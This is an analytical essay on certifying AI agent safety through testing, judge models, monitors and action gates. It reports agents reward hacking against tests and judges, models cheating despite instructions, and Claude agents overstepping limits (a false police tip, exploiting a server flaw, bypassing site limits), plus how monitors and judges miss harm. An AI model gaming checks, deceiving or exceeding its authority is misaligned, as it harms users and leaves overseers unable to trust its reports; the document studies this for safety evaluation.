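In the second row, training has made the model safer, but the correction still understates the harm by almost a factor of three. The judge used to miss 30% of the harm and now misses 75%, because training removed the harm it could detect. In the third row, subtle harm increases the model's reward, so training makes it more common. The judge then misses 90% of the harm, and the true rate is no lower than before. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser "preferentially exploits the region" where the judge and the real task disagree, because score is easiest to gain there.

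Fresh human labels can correct for the judge's errors if people can recognise the harm. One method takes the harm rate that people find in a small sample of the finished model's outputs, then adds the judge's rate on a large sample minus its rate on the small one. If both samples come from that model, the judge's errors cancel out on average, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Any mistakes people make in labelling still carry over into the estimate.

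### What happened when models trained against judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems with known answers. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters earned reward when a judge without the answer key accepted its solutions. In one run, the judge accepted 65% of solutions to held-out problems before training and 81% after. The share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%.

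If a wrong answer counts as a harm, the judged harm rate fell from 35% to 19% while the true rate stayed at about 76%. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, a correction fitted before training would have estimated the final true rate at about 41%. Using held-out problems did not prevent this error. A second judge from another model family also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, 62% compared with 35% before.

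The judge's pass rate rose in only three of the five runs, so the effect is not inevitable. It also disappeared when the judge solved each problem itself, without seeing the model's solution. That is a good remedy for tasks the judge can do, but it doesn't help when the model is more capable than its judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that, in tasks without a checkable answer, models trained against a small judge eventually earned very high scores from it while their scores from a much larger judge fell. The drop was smaller when the small judge reasoned before scoring. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that weaker judges within a model family are exploited faster.

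Judges do better when no model is trained against them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks. A developer should therefore keep the safety test's judge out of training, as it already does with the test data. This helps less if the training judge and the test judge make the same mistakes, as they did on the mathematics problems.

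### How often agents game their checks

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Vaid's agents did this when they tailored their code to a faulty test. Developers can now measure some forms of it directly. The security company Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker includes 25 scenarios where an agent can pass a check without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

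A constraint written beforehand, such as "do not pass a check without doing the task", would cover all of these cases. Gray Swan can measure violations because it designed the scenarios and knows where the shortcuts are. In ordinary work, someone would have to find the shortcut first. Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high for an agent with many opportunities to cheat. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan notes that agents have such opportunities many times a day. With 1,000 opportunities a day, an agent with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about eight times.

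These rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, but Rogero notes that models that don't cheat on the benchmark's standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model it uses as a monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was no substitute for monitoring, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

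Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

AISI's results support a less pessimistic view of the trend. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Gray Swan also recorded its lowest rates in some of the most capable models, which suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. But AISI adds that the same rate of cheating could do more damage in a more capable model, and that the cheating may not be easy to remove. None of these tests can confirm or rule out a takeover within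 three years. A low rate would also become weaker evidence if developers trained models to do well on the tracker.

### Would a written constraint have covered the incidents?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. The details below come from that report and from coverage by Search Engine Journal (*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), Mint (*Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*) and @IT (*「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, in Japanese).

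| What Claude did | Would a constraint written beforehand have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Only a broader one. The instructions barred logins, new accounts and destructive content, but not forms |
| Submitted a form despite an instruction to stop before the last step | Yes. The instruction existed, but the model expected another confirmation page |
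| Submitted a real government form when the practice copy was unavailable | Yes, if it said to use only the practice copy |
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | Yes, if it barred the use of security flaws |
| Used a token that a website gives every visitor to get data without paying | Unclear. People could disagree about whether this was allowed |
| Used an application on a website to accept its data-use agreement | Only if it covered indirect acceptance |
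| Used shortened web addresses to get around a length limit | The limit was itself a constraint, and the model kept to its letter |

Most of these constraints are easy to write in hindsight. Anthropic's new safeguards blocked every reported case in testing, but that is weak evidence that they would block the next unexpected action. The cases also took time to find. Claude sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28.

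A correct constraint can fail because the record is misleading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude broke into real systems during four security tests. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The constraint "attack only simulated targets" prohibits these attacks, but a judge who also believed the targets were simulated would have marked them as permitted.

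Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out some tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This second search found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring, though it could only find behaviour that the scan and Claude were able to recognise.

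Agents may also hide what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. A user who relies on the agent's own account of its work to label histories could easily mark such cases as harmless.

### More constraints, or broader ones

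One reply is to test many narrow constraints at once. Thomas and colleagues allow any number, each with its own harm measure gᵢ and failure probability δᵢ. If the δᵢ add up to δ, the chance of returning a policy that breaks any constraint is at most δ. With 100 constraints and δ = 0.05, an equal split gives each constraint 0.0005. Under Hoeffding's inequality, testing all 100 takes only about 2.5 times as much data as testing one with the same margin, because the same histories can be used for every constraint. Testing 10,000 takes about four times as much.

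Dividing δ among the constraints is more cautious than necessary when there is only one candidate policy. A policy that violates a constraint can pass only if the bound for that constraint fails, so testing each constraint at δ is enough.

The statistics therefore allow a long list of constraints, but labelling may be an obstacle, since 100 constraints on 4,000 histories require 400,000 judgements. Using a language model to make these judgements brings back the problem of judge error. A longer list also makes No Solution Found more likely, and some constraints conflict. For example, UMass points out that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The main problem is that the list leaves out any harm nobody thought to add.

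Constraints in ordinary language can cover more. "Do not deceive anyone outside the company" would have ruled out the false police tip, even if the person who wrote the rule had never thought of the police. But a person or a model has to judge whether each case breaks the rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* compared an LLM judge of code quality with expert ratings of 54 projects. The researchers tried tighter definitions and explicit rules for known defects, but only making the judge explain its reasons before scoring clearly helped. Even then, it matched the experts on only 28 of the 54 projects.

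Instructing the agent to obey the constraint is not enough either. An instruction may reduce harm, but testing is needed to measure by how much. Rogero cites a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models in simulated workplaces often took harmful actions despite direct commands not to.

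A third option is to limit side effects without specifying which ones are harmful. An operator might cap how many files an agent can change, how much money it can move, or how many outside systems it can alter. A program can count all of these. A ban on submitting anything to live websites would have prevented the false tip and the other two form submissions. Anthropic has gone further and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

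Such limits help least with the tasks for which a general agent is most useful. An agent that pays refunds has to move money, and a cap on the total does not separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. A limit on changes to outside systems would not have prevented Claude from obtaining data without paying, because Claude only read the data. The same limit may not prevent an agent from giving a patient dangerous advice, since the advice may change only what the patient believes.

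## Whether feasible testing can cover rare or irreversible harm

The safety test can bound the harm rate if deployment matches the test data, the agent never changes, its fallback is safe and the judge recognises every harm. Even then, establishing a very low limit may take more trials than anyone can run.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

If each trial does harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is about 3.0. Therefore

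p ≤ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For other failure probabilities, ln(1/δ) replaces the 3. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure at δ = 0.05 and 6.9 million at δ = 0.001, so reducing δ adds far fewer trials than reducing the limit by the same factor. A single failure during the test raises the total needed at δ = 0.05 to about 4.7 million.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean trials needed | Harmful events the limit permits in a billion tasks |
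|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Running three million trials may be feasible. If each takes an hour, 1,000 copies of an agent could finish them in about four months, though the trials would provide less information if the copies tend to fail together. Scoring the results is harder, because a person who spent one minute on each trial would need about 25 working years.

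The last column matters because people send language models billions of queries a day. To show that a deployment will cause fewer than one harmful event on average, a developer needs about three times as many trials without harm as the deployment has tasks.

Long tasks also require a low rate of harm per step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. If failures cluster in a few bad runs, the chance per task is lower than this calculation gives, so testing whole tasks is better than multiplying rates for single steps.

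A limit on average harm can take far more data. To get a margin no larger than the tolerated average, τ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

m ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2τ²),

where b is the largest possible harm. If b is a million times τ and δ is 0.05, m is about 1.5 × 10¹², even if no trial shows any harm.

Much of that number arises because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. If every score was zero, the rule of three limits the share of harmful trials to 3/m and the average harm to 3b/m, so 3 million trials are enough. No method that uses only the range of the scores can do much better, because an agent that causes the worst harm once in a million tasks will usually pass a shorter test. The user also has to state the worst possible harm beforehand. If the true worst case is ten times larger, the rule of three requires ten times as many trials and Hoeffding's inequality requires a hundred times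 as many.

### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

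Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

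The other shortcut is redundancy. If three versions of a program vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are that rare. The same problem arises with an AI agent and its monitor. If the agent attempts serious harm in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 10,000, the monitor will miss an attempt in one task in 100 million only if the agent's worst attempts are no harder to catch than the rest.

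Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. With no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A tester who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first.

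Strong prior evidence would improve these odds, but it is hard to find. Suppose a company's last ten products all met their reliability target. With no prior opinion of the company's methods, Littlewood and Strigini would still put the chance that the next product misses the target at 1/12, or about 8%. They recommended designing the surrounding system not to depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear regulators had taken this approach, and under their guidelines they never credited safety software with a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands.

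These results limit what anyone can prove before use. They do not show that such systems are dangerous, and commercial flight has been remarkably safe. Some engineers have cited the results to defend certifying aircraft software on good practice alone, without a demonstrated failure rate. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that use of their work but still consider its basic message correct. They add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

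Computing has become cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can now simulate very long tests, so the doubt is now whether the simulation and the program that checks its results can be trusted. Developers who test AI agents in simulated workplaces with automated judges face the same doubt about the workplaces and the judges.

Even a small doubt of this kind can outweigh the measured risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of a world where 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Similarly, suppose 3 million clean trials support a limit of one in a million for an agent, but there is a 1% chance that the simulation was misleading and the true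 rate is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and more trials in the same simulation will hardly reduce it.

Strigini suggests adding a backup argument for a weaker limit that would hold even if the main argument failed. If the bad airliner models could be shown to crash on at most one flight in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Operating without surprises also justifies more confidence over time, but someone has to accept the early risk.

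### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

The rule of three treats the agent as a black box and uses only whether it fails in trials. A developer who can look inside the agent, or choose its inputs, may learn about rare failures from fewer trials.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). Wu and Hilton used tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but they let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times.

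Their most accurate methods used importance weighting. Suppose one input in a million triggers the target in ordinary use, but a search produces inputs that trigger it half the time. If each triggering input is 500,000 times as common in the search as in ordinary use, it gets a weight of 1/500,000. The weighted average is still one in a million, but estimating it takes far fewer inputs than sampling from ordinary use.

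However, the search has to find the triggers. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, so that nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate. They therefore also tested methods that don't need an example of the failure. One records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. With 65,000 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target output. It was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance weighting.

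These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the adjustment and found that the search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest targets. Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases from the one before, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but no single stage is hard to measure.

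Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations, which they assume follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. On the same small models, their estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but varied more. Some were far too low because the assumed distribution did not fit the tails. Recombining activations tended to overestimate, which is the safer error if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Neither method produces an upper bound with a stated δ.

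Both papers used models with at most four layers and single-token targets. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied whole responses from models with up to billions of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest next token. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

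Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling needed by altering each model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighting the answers to match the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But small changes in wording had large effects. The estimated probability of harm from Qwen2.5-7B was zero for one request and 14% for a reworded version. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can detect the harm.

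### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, p, that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest p grows with the number of prompts, n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for this highest p often rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger n.

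For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = e⁻²⁰, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If the straight-line trend continues, each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for 10,000 prompts and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly have shown no harm.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000 attempts to obtain instructions for dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which is impressive for such a long extrapolation. They were too low 34% of the time, which is acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but an upper bound guaranteed with δ = 0.05 can be too low at most 5% of the time.

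The forecast avoids the need for millions of trials, but it relies on the line staying straight beyond the data. It also still relies on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts with good accuracy, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. Neither experiment reaches the scale of a real deployment, where nobody can check the forecast beforehand.

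### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers also look for failures directly, by writing hostile prompts or using automated search programs. This can take far fewer trials than random testing. If a search makes every failure trigger at least 10,000 times as common as in ordinary use, 300 attempts without a failure support the same upper limit on the ordinary failure rate as 3 million ordinary trials without one. The tester has to justify the factor of 10,000 for every trigger, including those that nobody has found.

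A successful search proves that a failure exists, but as Jones and colleagues point out, the failure may be too rare to matter in practice. A search can miss common failures by looking at the wrong kind of input or stopping too soon. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how well the search method finds failures of that kind. Planting known failures in a model would help measure this, though accidental failures may be harder to find.

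### When errors can be corrected

How much these limits matter depends on whether people can correct an error after it happens. In a low-stakes setting they can, and no single error does much harm. Suppose a refund agent makes a $50 mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A billion tasks would produce 100,000 mistakes and lose $5 million, or half a cent per task. The average loss is the right thing to limit here, and 30,000 clean trials are enough to certify the error rate. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a day, deployment adds another 30,000 trials every three days, and the operator can fix faults as they appear.

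In a high-stakes setting, a single error can be impossible to undo. Plaut and colleagues count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error, and measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If the risk is one in 10,000 per task, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37% over 10,000 tasks and 0.005% over 100,000. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion tasks would require a risk of no more than about one in 100 billion per task, and certifying that would take about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe.

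The same action can be low-stakes or high-stakes. Deleting a file is a small error if a backup exists, and a wrong payment is easy to reverse the same day but perhaps not a month later. Individually minor errors can also become serious if nobody notices them, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice Claude's false tip to the police. To treat a harm as low-stakes, operators therefore need evidence that people will detect it in time and be able to undo it. Operators can test both with ordinary sample sizes by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch and repair.

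## Which parts of the method remain usable

A developer who cannot meet all the assumptions can still use parts of the method, because each part depends on different conditions.

### What each part requires

Held-out testing bounds an agent's harm rate only for cases like those in the test, so a pass proves little if deployment differs. Testing can still reveal serious faults. An agent that does harm in 20% of ordinary cases has a serious fault regardless of what other cases it later encounters.

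Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, show that a pass can prove little when a safe world and a harmful one would produce the same test record, as in Chandak and colleagues' argument about arbitrary change. If a rule sees only the record and declines to decide with probability r, its chances of deploying the agent and of holding it back add up to 1 − r. Deploying is a mistake in the harmful world and holding back is a mistake in the safe one, so the rule's chance of error is at least (1 − r)/2 in at least one of them. For a rule that declines 20% of the time, this minimum is 40%. The argument doesn't show how often such pairs of worlds occur in practice.

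Separating the search from the test requires the fewest assumptions. The test data must have had no influence on the choice of candidate, but the environment need not be stationary and no trusted baseline is needed. Developers can easily break this condition by accident. If an agent fails and they read the failed histories, fix those faults and rerun the same test, the new candidate depends on the test data, so the proof no longer applies if it passes. They can learn from the failures, but they need fresh data for the next test.

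Allowing the algorithm to return No Solution Found requires an acceptable fallback and an organisation willing to use it. Behera and Payal make this output more informative with a monitor that returns "deploy", "hold", "cannot determine" or "unsupported". "Hold" means that the harm rate is above the limit, which is a reason to change the agent. "Cannot determine" means that there is too little evidence, which is a reason to collect more data. No Solution Found does not distinguish these two cases. "Unsupported" means that the operator has declared the data biased or the conditions changed.

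Declaring a maximum failure rate in advance stops developers from choosing a convenient limit after they see the results. It also gives outsiders a claim to check, even if no proof supports that claim. If a developer declares a harm rate below 1% and the first 1,000 tasks include 30 harms, the declaration was almost certainly wrong for those tasks. The failure probability δ is much harder to check, because each release provides only one trial of it.

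### A claim that a test can support

The method is easiest to defend for bounded tasks. Seldonian ML suggests using it for insulin dosing and sepsis treatment, and reports that researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of some of the guarantees. Those proofs show that the guarantees follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold.

A narrow version of the refund agent would also qualify. Customers fill in a standard form, and the agent either pays the claim or passes it to a clerk. The operator draws 10,000 recent claims at random and runs the agent on copies of them, without paying anything. Investigators then check every claim that the agent would have paid and find 20 frauds, a harm rate of 0.2%. With δ = 0.05, the exact binomial upper bound is about 0.29%, below the limit of 0.5% that the operator set beforehand. The operator could then make this claim:

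> The approval procedure had at most a 5% chance of approving an agent that pays fraudulent claims in more than 0.5% of cases in May, provided that:
>
> 1. the agent keeps the same weights, instructions, tools and settings as in the test, and has no memory between claims;
> 2. the test claims were an independent random sample of the claims from March and April, and were not used to build or choose the agent;
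> 3. claims in May come from the same distribution as the test claims, even after fraudsters have had time to react to the agent;
> 4. the investigators recognised every fraud that the agent would have paid;
> 5. the operator tested one candidate once, and fixed the limit and the 5% before seeing any results;
> 6. clerks can take over safely if the agent fails the test or a condition stops holding.

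The test does not support the unconditional claim:

> There is a 95% chance that the refund agent is safe.

This version leaves out all six conditions. It also treats the 5% as a probability about one particular agent, not about the approval procedure. And "safe" covers harms nobody tested for, such as leaking a customer's address.

The operator controls the first, second and fifth conditions. It can check the investigators by planting known frauds, and check the clerks by having them take over for a day. The third condition concerns the future, so the operator has to keep monitoring it after launch.

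### Monitoring that stays valid at every look

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one analysis of the data. An operator who recomputes it every day and acts on the first bad result will raise false alarms at a rate far above δ. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two tools that remain valid no matter when the operator stops checking. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges that all contain the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a claim.

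An e-process works like a series of bets. Suppose the operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is at most 1%, using stakes that suit a rate of 5%. Each harm multiplies the money by 5%/1% = 5, and each harmless task multiplies it by 95%/99%, or about 0.96. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × (0.05/0.01) + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

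If the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. A quantity like this, which never rises on average, is called a supermartingale. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, by Ville's inequality, which also supports the Bayesian guardrail. The operator can therefore check after every task and raise the alarm at $20.

Three harms in the first 47 tasks would be enough to set off the alarm. If the agent's true harm rate is 5% from the start, the alarm takes about 90 tasks on average to sound, and the agent does harm about four times before then.

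Singh (2026) explains in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that the tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of harm on each task, given everything that came before, stays within the limit. This makes the method better suited than Hoeffding's inequality to agents whose actions affect later tasks.

If the true harm rate is 2%, twice the limit, this bet usually loses money and may never raise the alarm. Singh addresses this by spreading the initial stake over many possible harm rates. A long run of harmless tasks also delays detection. After 1,000 of them, the initial $1 has shrunk to about $10⁻¹⁸, so detecting a rise in the harm rate to 5% would take nearly 1,100 more tasks and about 54 harms. Starting a new bet every week shortens the delay, but each new bet needs its own share of δ.

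Behera and Payal build a simple confidence sequence by dividing δ among the looks, giving δ/(n(n + 1)) to the nth. After 1,000 outcomes with δ = 0.05, the margin is about 9.4 percentage points either side, compared with 4.3 for a single look. In simulations with a 15% harm limit, they varied how far the true rate was from the limit, how rare the affected group was, and how many outcomes went missing. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful agents within 20,000 attempted observations in only four of 18 settings. Its guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent, that each group's harm rate is stable, and that outcomes do not go missing because they were harmful.

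In a bounded task, a monitor can ignore changes that don't matter. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict loan defaults. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model rated the right loans as risky, so a general rise in defaults does not by itself trigger an alarm.

All these monitors detect a raised harm rate only after harm has occurred. If a shop learns of a fraud two months late, its monitor is also two months behind. That delay may be tolerable for refunds, but a monitor that has to observe a catastrophe before it can detect a problem cannot prevent that catastrophe. Singh ran experiments with agents that an adversary could manipulate after certification. Live monitoring that could stop an agent reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, partly because the agents carried out fewer tasks.

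### Checks before each action

An operator can put a gate between the agent and its tools to prevent a harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Some rules for this assistant need no statistics. A program can add up the day's transfers to each recipient and block any that would exceed a cap, or block all messages after the user withdraws permission. Such a gate works even if the environment changes, as long as its records are correct.

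However, a gate can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment. It cannot guarantee, for example, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it must allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

Other rules, such as a ban on sending personal information to unapproved recipients, require judgement. For these, a judge model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold in three steps.

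1. Collect n examples of forbidden actions and rank them by score.
2. Set the threshold at the kth lowest score. A new forbidden action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a chance of at most k/(n + 1) of scoring below the threshold and getting through.
3. Choose the largest k that keeps this chance within δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a task. The chance of letting through a forbidden action at any step is then at most δ.

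With δ = 0.05 and H = 100 steps, each step can have at most a 0.0005 chance of a miss. Even k = 1 requires 1,999 examples, and with fewer the gate can meet the limit only by blocking everything. The operator could instead calibrate on whole tasks, which removes the division by H and lowers the minimum to 19 recorded tasks. Those tasks must then be representative from beginning to end.

Like Conformal Policy Control, this method limits the average risk over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a worse gate. Its important advantage over the safety test is that the certificate still holds if attempts at forbidden actions become more common, because the proof allows for one at every step. A rise in fraud from 2% to 20% of cases would not invalidate the certificate, but a new kind of fraud that the judge scores differently could.

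The paper tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents. Each calibration used half of the malicious instructions, which was too few for δ = 0.05, so every gate blocked everything at that level. At δ = 0.10, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones. In a separate test, a short false claim of approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

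The paper also ran a small agent with two different gates, for 949 runs per condition.

| | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The first gate clearly made the agent safer, but it also stopped the agent from doing a large share of its work. The second gate's effect on attacks could have been due to chance. In runs of the same 389 tasks with and without the first gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. Blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, so the operator has to test the agent and gate together because logs from an agent without a gate are not enough to predict how it will behave with one.

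### Layers with monitored conditions

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose combining several checks, each with its own stated assumption, monitor and fallback. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home.

| Layer | What it checks | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules | It rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours |
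| Operational | Whether current conditions are among those the robot is certified for | It cancels a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Whether each movement is safe | It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path |

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. For example, the functional layer's guarantee against collisions holds only under the conditions that the operational layer has approved. If the corridor becomes too dark for the cameras, the operational layer should detect this and stop or restrict the robot, a step that an ordinary safety test lacks.

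Suppose the three layers work in 95%, 90% and 92% of tasks. In the worst case, no two layers fail on the same task, so 5% + 10% + 8% = 23% of tasks have a failure and at least 77% are safe. The result may be better if earlier layers remove plans that would have made later layers fail. If the later layers succeed on 94% and 96% of the plans that reach them, the system is safe in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%, of tasks. Bensalem and colleagues chose these figures for illustration, but they show that several fairly reliable layers can add up to a system that is unsafe in a sizeable share of tasks.

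The monitors can also fail. Bensalem and colleagues cite a finding that leading language models missed about 12% of requests outside their intended domain, and 71% of disguised ones. A purpose-built monitor should do better, but the operator has to measure its error rate too. Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities reliably when an agent's steps depend on one another, or how to update them as conditions drift. Their argument that three layers are necessary fits a robot well but is less convincing for an agent that only handles documents, because it has no movements to control.

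### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have stated their conclusions about their most capable models in words, comparisons and observed frequencies. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions as "very low but not negligible". In July, it again rated alignment risk very low for Claude Opus 5, partly because the model was no more capable overall than one it had already assessed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires developers to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of highly capable models before deployment, and OpenAI used nearly the same words when it judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards adequate for release. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol.

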